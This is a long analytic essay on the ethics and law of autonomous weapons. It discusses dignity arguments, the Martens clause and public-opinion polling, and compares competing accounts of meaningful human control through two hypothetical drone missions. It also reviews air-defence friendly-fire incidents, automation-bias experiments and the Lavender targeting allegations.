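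With today's weapons, the person who launches them seems to be the one who decides to kill. The dignity argument is then reduced to a complaint about how little that person may have considered. A commander who sends a drone to a bend in the road where scouts have just seen a launcher has thought about a few particular people, even without knowing their names, while one who has it search the whole road has thought only about a type of vehicle. The wrong is therefore a matter of degree, and some artillery fire may be worse than some autonomous attacks. The ICRC takes a similar position in asking for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack.

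*Crimes of dispassion* raises a different worry, that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who launch them as well as those they target. It argues that official authorisation and routine already wear down moral restraint, and that the technology strengthens both. This is partly a prediction about behaviour, so evidence could refute it. If it is true, an officer who launches the hundredth drone of the week may no longer bother to think about what he is doing, even if he is capable of understanding it.

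### People and objects

All these arguments concern the killing of people. A Phalanx gun that shoots down a missile violates nobody's dignity or rights. The ICRC considers the ethical concerns most acute for weapons that target people directly. In 2018 it suggested that these concerns might rule out such weapons altogether, and it later proposed that states ban them. It also said that the same concerns might limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to human life.

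That qualification matters because many military objects have people in them. A drone that destroys a tank may kill a crew of three or four without its software registering them even as data points. If it is wrong for someone to die by a process that cannot grasp the value of a life, the tank crew seem to have the same complaint as the soldier in the wood. The right-reasons argument applies equally to both.

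There is still a good case for treating weapons that target objects differently from weapons that target people. If a weapon targets tanks, the crew can get out of danger by leaving the tank and walking away, even if nobody is there to hear them surrender. An infantryman has no such option against a weapon that targets people, because it detects his body, and he may still match the target profile after he has surrendered.

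This holds much better for tanks and radars than for objects in general. Fighters often travel in ordinary pickup trucks, and an army that programs a drone to attack pickup trucks is really targeting the people inside. Propane tanks at a petrol station are objects too, and the customers standing beside them may not know to move.

### The Martens clause and public opinion

Moral revulsion has a place in the law of war through the *Martens clause*, which first appeared in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and which states later included in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause still protects civilians and combatants under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". An army therefore cannot assume a weapon is lawful just because no treaty forbids it.

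Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a binding test that a weapon can fail or an ethical guideline. The ICRC points out that ideas of humanity and conscience have at least driven states to negotiate bans. The Red Cross appealed to the "conscience of humanity" when it campaigned against blinding laser weapons, which states prohibited in 1995. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons uses the clause's language.

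It is also unclear how to find out what the public conscience dictates. The ICRC sees it expressed in, among other things, the efforts of veterans, doctors, religious leaders and victims. The World Council of Churches, for instance, holds that letting machines make decisions that could lead to death undermines "the God-given dignity of every human being". Opinion polls may be another sign, and in 2018 the ICRC judged that the polls to date suggested general opposition to autonomous weapons.

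The political scientist Michael Horowitz had already cast doubt on such polls in 2016 with an experiment on Americans. Respondents became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also more willing to use the weapons to protect American troops. Campaigners could not infer from general opposition to the weapons what people would accept once they felt threatened.

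The largest recent study is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online between January and March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. Respondents also rated their agreement with moral statements about autonomous weapons on another seven-point scale.

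The automatic system was the least popular use in every country. Yet only in Britain did its average rating fall below 4, the middle of the scale. These are the average answers in eight of the countries:

| Country | Agree that machines should never decide about life and death without human control | Agree that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable | Consider the automatic defence system appropriate |
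|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 6.13 | 5.52 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.65 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 5.43 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 5.15 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.73 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.71 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.36 | 5.06 |

In the same countries, the average rating for analysing satellite images was between 5.04 and 5.40.

The columns are hard to reconcile. In Spain, people agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions, but on average they rated a machine that makes them as fairly appropriate. The wording probably explains part of this, because the question described a *defence* system and "enemy units" could be vehicles or drones. Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral objections would count for more if the question described an attack. Some respondents may also agree with any principle that sounds noble until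 they consider a specific case. Between a tenth and a third of people in these eight countries did not rate the automatic system, so many had no view on it.

Jungherr and colleagues also examined which attitudes went with support, using standardised coefficients so that the strength of different predictors could be compared. People who more strongly opposed lethal autonomy on moral grounds supported the automatic system less (−0.17), but the belief that AI benefits society predicted support about four times as strongly (0.74). For all six uses together, the moral objection was almost unrelated to support (−0.02). People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they feared falling behind an enemy. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether any of these attitudes caused people's support or opposition.

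Even a perfect survey could not settle whether autonomous killing is wrong. Large majorities once accepted slavery, and many of the American troops surveyed in Iraq would have allowed torture. The Martens clause appeals to conscience, which presumably means what people would think after serious reflection, and few Ipsos respondents can have thought for long about machines that kill. The sample also left out Ukraine, where people have more reason than most to have thought about them. Campaigners can fairly cite the study as evidence that autonomous killing troubles people more than other military uses of AI, but the survey included no question about support for a ban.

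## What meaningful human control requires

People in the Ipsos survey agreed strongly that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, but nobody asked them what counts as control. A commander who launches an autonomous drone has chosen the drone, the area and the kind of target, which is some control but perhaps not enough. Campaigners, philosophers and military analysts have proposed several tests of how much control is enough, and two imaginary missions help to compare them.

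In the radar mission, a commander sends a drone to destroy either of two enemy air-defence radars on a desert plateau five kilometres across. The radars are mounted on lorries and have crews. Scouts photographed the plateau an hour ago and saw no houses or traffic. The drone dives only onto a source of the signal this type of radar emits, and it stops searching after 20 minutes.

In the town mission, the commander sends the same type of drone to spend up to 12 hours hunting for an army vehicle on the roads around a town. Its software recognises vehicles by their shape and heat. Neither drone has a radio link, so nobody can watch either one or call it back.

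### Where the phrase came from

Richard Moyes and the campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and Article 36 made it central. The phrase had appeared at least once before, in a work on robotic warfare from 2001 or 2002 cited in Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*

The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. In a 2011 doctrine note, however, the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that reports targets to a supervisor, and said that letting the drone fire by itself would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) that somebody always sets some parameters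 of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes nothing until the government explains how much control it means.

Article 36 asked for three things in every individual attack:

- *Information.* The people planning the attack need to know about the target area, the aim of the mission, the weapon's likely effects, and why any particular object has come up as a target.
- *Action.* A person must start the attack by a positive act.
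- *Accountability.* Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Many people who adopted the phrase dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned in 2014 that this left it unclear what humans were supposed to control. The commander in the town mission, for example, controls the weapon system by specifying where it goes and what it looks for, but has not considered any individual attack.

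In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36 (2016) accepts that an attack can involve more than one target but wants attacks to be limited in space and time. Otherwise an army could treat a whole campaign as one attack, judge it lawful overall, and never examine the strikes within it. The group argues that a larger area or a longer search always means less control when the surroundings are equally complex, because the user can predict less. A large area of sea may still be easier to understand than a small area of land.

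The radar mission probably meets this standard. The town mission does not, because 12 hours of traffic will produce many situations that each need their own judgement. Article 36 adds that a weapon operating for a long time may need a way for a person to intervene.

### What the commander has to know

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) started from weapons that armies already use. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, they hold that a fighter pilot has meaningful control when firing at an aircraft too far away to see, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide. Writing in Just Security, they argued that a definition that rules out many weapons armies have used for decades without controversy must have missed what is new about autonomy.

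One proposal for meaningful human control has three components. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, must make effective control possible.

The radar mission passes if trials have shown that the drone reliably homes in on the right signal. The town mission fails because the commander cannot know at eight in the morning who will be driving past the town at six in the evening.

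Horowitz and Scharre also ask why meaningful human control is needed when the laws of war already exist. Some people see it as a way to ensure that weapons can comply with those laws. Others see it as a separate principle that could make a weapon illegal even if it satisfied every existing rule. Horowitz and Scharre ask the second group what problem would remain with such a weapon, and find three suggested answers: nobody might be accountable for a malfunction, people ought to make moral judgements themselves, and a faulty weapon could strike many wrong targets.

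They conclude that meaningful control should mainly help armies use weapons lawfully, so their test is fairly easy to pass. The test won't satisfy someone who thinks that being killed by a machine wrongs a soldier even when the killing is lawful.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked what control is, borrowing an idea from the debate about free will. According to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people have "guidance control" over an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. Roughly, a driver controls the car if they would brake on seeing a child in the road.

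Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people who act through machines, and set two conditions.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If a bus full of evacuees stops beside one of the radars, the commander has a strong reason not to strike, and a system that tracked this reason would hold fire.

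*Tracing* requires that people can follow what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understands it. An officer's signature on the launch order is not enough if the officer does not know what the weapon tends to mistake for a tank.

Neither condition requires a human in the loop, and having one guarantees neither. A highly autonomous system could in principle satisfy both.

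In the radar mission, tracing is easy if the commander understands the drone. Tracking is harder to judge. The drone would strike even if the bus arrived, so on a strict reading it does not respond to that reason not to strike. A more generous reading would count only reasons with a realistic chance of arising on that plateau in 20 minutes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to favour the strict reading, since they conclude that autonomous weapons probably cannot track the reasoning that international law requires.

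The town mission fails the tracking condition on either reading. It could still meet the tracing condition if a commander who fully understood the risks ordered it anyway. Someone can therefore be to blame for what happens without having control over it, so a rule that required only a responsible officer would not ensure tracking.

### Different weapons, different levels of control

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini give the human three roles, which are meant to answer the main objections to autonomous weapons. As a "fail-safe actor", the person stops the weapon when a fault would lead it to attack civilians or cause excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", the person has enough control for a court to convict them fairly if the attack is a crime. As a "moral agency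 enactor", the person, rather than a machine, makes the decisions about people's lives.

No single arrangement suits every weapon, in their view. They adapt a scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
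4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set before launch, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could agree on if-then rules for exceptions, based on what a weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For instance, if a weapon only shoots down incoming missiles and its surroundings are predictable, supervision at level 4 would be enough. This would permit guns such as the Phalanx. A weapon that attacks people or crewed vehicles in a desert without civilians would need approval at level 3, so that somebody could check whether the enemy soldiers were wounded or surrendering. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would be reasons for more control.

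Both missions are at level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini generally reject. They allow that limits on area and time could be enough if they were tight enough for people to reliably trace the choice of target to a human. Their discussion of the Brimstone, a British missile, suggests that the radar mission would not qualify. In one mode, the Brimstone searches a box that an operator has marked out. They think a link between the operator and the target is missing even then, though they call it a borderline case. They are more worried about a newer version of the Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours in search of radars. In that time, the enemy might move a radar next to a school.

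The Brimstone missile's history supports their caution. An earlier version worked only autonomously and did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force already owned the missile and wanted to use it, but thought a war fought among civilians required more human control, so it had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

The scale measures who does what, not how well they do it. An operator at level 3 who approves every suggestion without looking ranks above a commander at level 5 who has spent an hour studying an empty plateau, but the operator may have less real control. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise the problem and ask for better training and for software that can explain its suggestions in terms people understand, but neither would change the ranking.

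### Limits set before launch

The philosopher Nathan Wood, whose work on definitions came up earlier, thinks that people pay too much attention to the moment of the strike. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that an off-the-loop weapon can be under meaningful control. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A machine doesn't decide anything. It carries out a process that people have set up.
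2. Before the process starts, people can narrow down what it might do.
3. If they understand the weapon well enough to foresee its effects reasonably well, its strikes carry out their intentions, and the weapon extends their will.
4. A weapon that extends its user's will is under meaningful human control, even if nobody can intervene after launch.

In practice, people keep control of an autonomous weapon mostly by limiting what it can do. Some limits are physical. A drone with one grenade cannot bring down an apartment block, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Users can also restrict the type of target, for example by making the weapon hold fire unless its radar, microphones and ground-vibration sensors all detect a permitted type, or by loading a list of markings that identify targets it must not attack.

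Users should also limit where and for how long a weapon operates, based on its weaknesses. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when farmers have stopped work but tanks are still in the fields.

Commanders are well placed to limit where and when an autonomous weapon is used and what types of target it can attack. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that these choices can matter more than a last-minute intervention by an operator. By the time commanders make them, developers have already made other choices, such as which images to train the software on.

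Wood's best comparison is with a grenade. A soldier who throws one into a building cannot call it back or be certain who is inside, yet hardly anyone would say the soldier has no control over it. The same goes for long-range artillery. If meaningful control required the power to intervene until impact, armies would have lacked it for centuries.

Wood calls some definitions of meaningful human control "bans in disguise". If control means that a person must take part in each strike, every off-the-loop weapon fails by definition, so the principle cannot help people judge these weapons as it was supposed to. Such a definition could also rule out missile defences that must fire without waiting for a person, and perhaps older weapons that release several warheads over an area.

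This criticism applies best to Human Rights Watch (2016), which takes meaningful control to mean control over selecting and engaging targets. But Human Rights Watch isn't disguising much, since it openly campaigns for a ban. The criticism is less fair to Article 36, which by 2016 accepted that one attack may include several targets and suggested a power to intervene mainly for longer missions.

Wood also points out that a human in the loop can have too little control. People at a headquarters who formally approve each strike may still hand over their judgement to the software that recommends targets, which Wood calls "will-offloading". A commander launching a drone with no radio link at least has to think about what might go wrong, because it will be impossible to intervene after launch.

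Wood does not claim that every use of such weapons is acceptable. In the argument, Wood assumes that armies act in good faith, that users are competent and that the weapon does not keep learning in the field. Wood also says that responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time.

### When the surroundings change

Wood is convincing about the radar mission because the commander has considered one small place, one kind of object and a short time. Wood's argument weakens as the mission gets longer, even if nothing else changes.

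Suppose a civilian car crosses the plateau at random, once every 50 hours on average. The chance that at least one car appears during a search of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/50), which is about 0.7% for 20 minutes and about 21% for 12 hours. The drone will not target the car, which has no radar, but the car could be passing a radar when the drone strikes. The commander would have set the same area and target type for both searches, but would know much less about what the strike might do in the 12-hour search.

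The risk to civilians is far higher in the town mission. Suppose 30 civilian vehicles use the roads every hour and one army vehicle uses them every two hours. Over 12 hours, that makes 360 civilian vehicles and 6 army ones. If the software flags 95% of army vehicles and 2% of civilian ones, as in the earlier example, it would flag about 6 army vehicles and 7 civilian ones if it kept watching for the full 12 hours. The drone can attack only once, and there is a 56% chance that the vehicle it attacks is civilian.

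Cutting the search to 20 minutes would not improve those odds by itself, because the drone would encounter fewer vehicles of both kinds. The shorter search would help if scouts had just spotted three army lorries on the road. The drone would then encounter those three and about 10 civilian vehicles, and the chance that it attacks a civilian would fall to about 7%. Short missions are safer mainly because the commander's information is still true when the drone strikes.

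Wood says that people who fire blindly into the air still control their guns, though with criminal negligence. Similarly, a soldier who knows that a weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers, takes some precautions and then hits a bulldozer has not lost control of the weapon. On Wood's account, then, the commander in the town mission may have meaningful control and be using it terribly. This is consistent, and it has the merit of leaving the commander responsible. But it makes control a poor test of whether to launch, because reckless commanders can pass it, and Article 36 wanted a standard that they would fail.

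Wood's objection to tracking has a similar weakness. Wood imagines setting an office thermostat and forgetting that a visiting colleague will fall ill if the room is cold. The thermostat cannot respond to this reason, yet Wood controls it and has just been forgetful. Wood thinks this would be true even if nobody could change the setting after early morning. That is fair if the visit was scheduled. If the colleague turns up unannounced that afternoon, Wood still controls the thermostat but could not have kept the colleague warm. Anyone who drives into the drone's search area after launch is like the unannounced visitor, except that a commander near a town can be sure that somebody will come.

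The commander's intentions can change too. Suppose the two armies agree on a ceasefire six hours into the town mission, and in the seventh hour the drone finds and destroys an army lorry. The commander wanted such strikes that morning but no longer does. This could also happen with an artillery shell, but only during the minute or so it is in the air. Wood accepts that precautions must grow as the gap between launch and impact grows. For a 12-hour gap near a town, it is hard to think of a precaution that would be enough without some way to stop the drone.

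### Watching, vetoing and aborting

A radio link would let an operator control the weapon during the mission. Just Security lists three tasks for operators: guiding the weapon by authorising adjustments, observing what it does, and terminating an attack that is about to break the law or go beyond the mission. In the town mission, an operator with a live picture could notice that the "army lorry" has a family in the back.

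The operator might have to approve each strike, or might only be able to veto it. These arrangements can look almost the same on a screen, but if the radio link fails, a drone that needs approval will hold fire, while one that attacks unless vetoed will go ahead. Since armies want autonomy largely because enemies jam radio links, an operator may be unable to send a veto when one is needed.

Permission could also expire every 20 minutes, with the drone stopping its search unless the commander renewed the mission on the basis of fresh information. The 12-hour mission would then need a launch decision and 35 renewals. This comes close to what Article 36 asks for, since a person would keep judging the situation as it changed. The drone would still need a communications link or have to fly back for new orders, and the renewals would achieve little if the commander granted every one out of habit.

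Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, thinks "meaningful" invites this kind of habit. An army can install a kill switch and appoint a responsible officer without anyone paying attention to what the weapon is doing. Holland Michel prefers "mindful" control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted. For example, the weapon's interface could require the user to check other sources for civilians nearby before approving an attack. After an accident, investigators could also ask whether the user had been attentive.

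That question is useful, but a commander needs information as well as attention. In the town mission, even a fully attentive commander would know nothing about the road at six in the evening, and should probably keep the drone on the ground.

### Command instead of control

Negotiators in Geneva have moved away from "meaningful" and now speak of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" with "command". They argue that "control" assumes fairly simple machines and a person who manages every detail, and that as machines become more capable, people should direct them more the way officers direct their subordinates.

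Their model is *mission command*, which goes back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's command philosophy. The commander explains the operation's purpose, the intended result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to carry it out. Command is also broader than control. In Australian military doctrine, it includes responsibility, authority and accountability, as well as making decisions and leading people.

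The proposal is attractive because a subordinate learns much more from an order such as "Stop the enemy from reinforcing the town before tomorrow's attack" than from a list of vehicle shapes. A lieutenant with this order would let an army lorry pass if it was carrying wounded soldiers away from the town, and would stop attacking altogether on hearing of a ceasefire.

But the lieutenant can do this because he or she understands the purpose of an order and has to answer for how it is carried out. Mission command depends on trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines meet several of its principles only in some contexts. Mission command also requires the commander to monitor progress, which is impossible with a drone that has no link. If anything, the town mission fails more clearly as an example of command than of control. The radar mission leaves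 so little to the drone's initiative that calling it command rather than control makes hardly any difference.

Speaking of weapons as subordinates is also risky. A general can share the blame with a lieutenant who commits a crime, but not with a drone, and the word "command" could make this easier to forget.

### The two missions compared

None of these writers discussed the two missions, so the verdicts below are inferences from their accounts.

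| Account | Radars on an empty plateau, 20 minutes | Vehicles near a town, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably enough control | Not enough: one judgement cannot cover so many situations |
| Human Rights Watch | Not enough: no person selects the target | Not enough, for the same reason |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough, given good testing and training | Not enough: the commander knows too little |
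| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes tracing, but passes tracking only on a generous reading | Fails tracking, even if it passes tracing |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Probably not enough unless a person approves the strike | Not enough |
| Wood | Enough | Possibly enough control, but irresponsible use |
| Holland Michel | Enough only if close attention before launch counts | Not enough: nobody can attend to what is happening |
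| Hepworth and colleagues | Probably enough, though nobody can monitor the drone | Not enough: the drone cannot understand the purpose of its orders |

None of the accounts supports launching the town mission, including Wood's, though Wood might say that the commander has control. The accounts disagree about the radar mission. Wood seems to be right that it is under meaningful control, because the commander has made an informed decision about a particular place and a short time, and can answer for it. It is still troubling that the radar crews cannot surrender to the drone. That is a reason to be careful with any weapon that kills people without someone watching, including artillery, and it may justify requiring human approval where a communications link would work.

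Requiring a person to approve every strike would not be enough. Such a rule would forbid the radar mission, but it would allow the town mission if the drone had a link to a tired operator who pressed "approve".

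## Why an operator at the controls may not be in control

Armies already know a lot about operators who press "approve" without being able to judge what they are approving. For decades, air-defence crews have supervised machines that find, classify and shoot at targets faster than people can, and official inquiries have examined several of their worst mistakes.

### The Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so a human is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is only "on the loop".

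Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar screen indicating that a radar-homing missile was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

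The crew had followed their rules, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), but they could check very little:

- The computer's criteria for this kind of missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. A Tornado starting its descent met them.
- The Tornado's encrypted identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
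- Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew kept in touch by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of who was flying where.

The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The American inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

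Commanders now wanted a second check before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby, but they left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode this made the system fire. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

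US Central Command gave a different account, which The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises. In this account, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and each group's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch. In Hawley's version, the officer did not know or did not remember what the order would do. The accounts therefore conflict on whether anyone meant to fire, but the extra human step failed in both.

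The Patriots had also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. At that ratio, a system that mistook one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile would produce as many false alarms as real ones. The panel found that a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to these conditions, and recommended giving operators more control.

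### The Vincennes

The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988 seems to support the opposite recommendation. The American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner accurately. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how the crew still came to believe that an F-14 fighter was attacking them.

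One operator picked up a military identification signal and reported an F-14. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen, but for about 90 seconds the receiver kept picking up signals from the area around the airport, so the signal may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Shortly before the captain fired, another operator began reporting that the aircraft was losing height. The ship's recordings show that the airliner climbed the whole time and was above 12,000 feet.

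The large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers, could not show altitude. A small read-out in front of his main air-defence adviser could show it, but the adviser did not look at it and later said, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers had known of the approaching aircraft for less than four minutes. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had sent books and equipment flying in the control room. When an officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the report, and a few minutes later he fired.

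Navy medical experts suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", the tendency, noted by Arkin, to fit new information to an existing belief. The investigators judged that Rogers had acted prudently given what the crew told him, but that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer.

People may not have caused the whole error, however. According to Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, the airliner's track number had changed, and Rogers asked about the old one. The computer had reassigned that number to an American jet more than a hundred miles away, which really was descending. If so, the crew gave him a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. The original investigators had instead suggested that an operator misread the display or that people mistook falling range figures for altitude.

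It is also unclear whether a fully automatic Vincennes would have spared the airliner. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and the task force's instructions were to treat every aircraft from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". A machine that followed those instructions might have fired on anything that kept approaching and ignored warnings. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, a more advanced ship, had better information.

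Taken alone, the Vincennes case might persuade someone to remove the operators, and the Patriot case to give them more power. To know whether operators help, a military would have to count the bad shots they prevent as well as those they cause. The prevented ones are hard to count because they leave no wreckage and rarely lead to an inquiry.

### Time, information, trust and skill

These crews had too little time, and the waiting beforehand made this worse. After the Patriot shootings, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect such vigilance. People monitor machines badly when nothing happens for hours, and they need time to work out what is going on when something does.

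They also had too little independent information. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot's screen shows the computers' conclusions as icons. An operator who sees only a missile icon has no grounds for disagreeing with the computers and needs a second source, such as a radio call to someone who knows which aircraft are due back.

When a system has been right a thousand times, operators trust it, and checking it again feels like a waste of effort. Hawley recalls that the Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War proud of the Patriot, became complacent, and then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

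Operators also lose skills they don't use. In a briefing reported by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied". Automation handles the easy cases and leaves people the unusual ones, which they have practiced least. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

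Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that decades of small steps in air defence have reduced the operator's part in particular decisions to use force and set a poor precedent for what counts as meaningful control. They catalogued 28 systems with automated features and analysed well-known failures, including Iran's destruction of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. Because they chose well-known failures, the study cannot establish how often operators lose control, but it shows that the problem extends beyond one American missile. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems.

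### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough *automation bias*. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a classic experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid failed to warn them of a problem, they missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% followed it, although the other instruments showed it was wrong.

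*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a more military task, identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their minds. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could make operators more likely to rely on AI too much. But the participants were civilians answering a survey, and people have had much more experience of AI since.

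In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. Participants had committed to an answer before they learned the robot's, which is a sensible precaution to ask of operators, but it did not prevent these reversals.

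Language models can have a similar effect on professionals. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate such advice critically. Diagnosing patients differs from choosing targets, but the doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, far longer than a Patriot crew gets.

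### Lavender

The best-known allegation of automatic approval in war concerns Lavender, Israeli military software that handles intelligence. It is not an autonomous weapon; people approved the targets and carried out the strikes.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on the Israeli army's use of Lavender in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system rated how likely people were to be militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90% of the time. After that, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and one said, "I had zero added value as a human."

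The Israeli military denied this, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law.

The two accounts cannot both be right about how much checking took place, and outsiders cannot inspect the system or the records. Several officers gave the same detailed account, but six people may not have seen the whole process. If they are right, the human check was nearly worthless. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through all 37,000 in 26 eight-hour days. Confirming that a target is male might reveal that a phone has passed to someone's wife, but not that the software has mistaken a civil defence worker for a fighter. An error rate of 10% would mean that 3,700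 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked.

A person approved each named target, but approval adds little control if that person has no time to find a reason to refuse.

### Who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to a highly automated system may absorb the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude lost control. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

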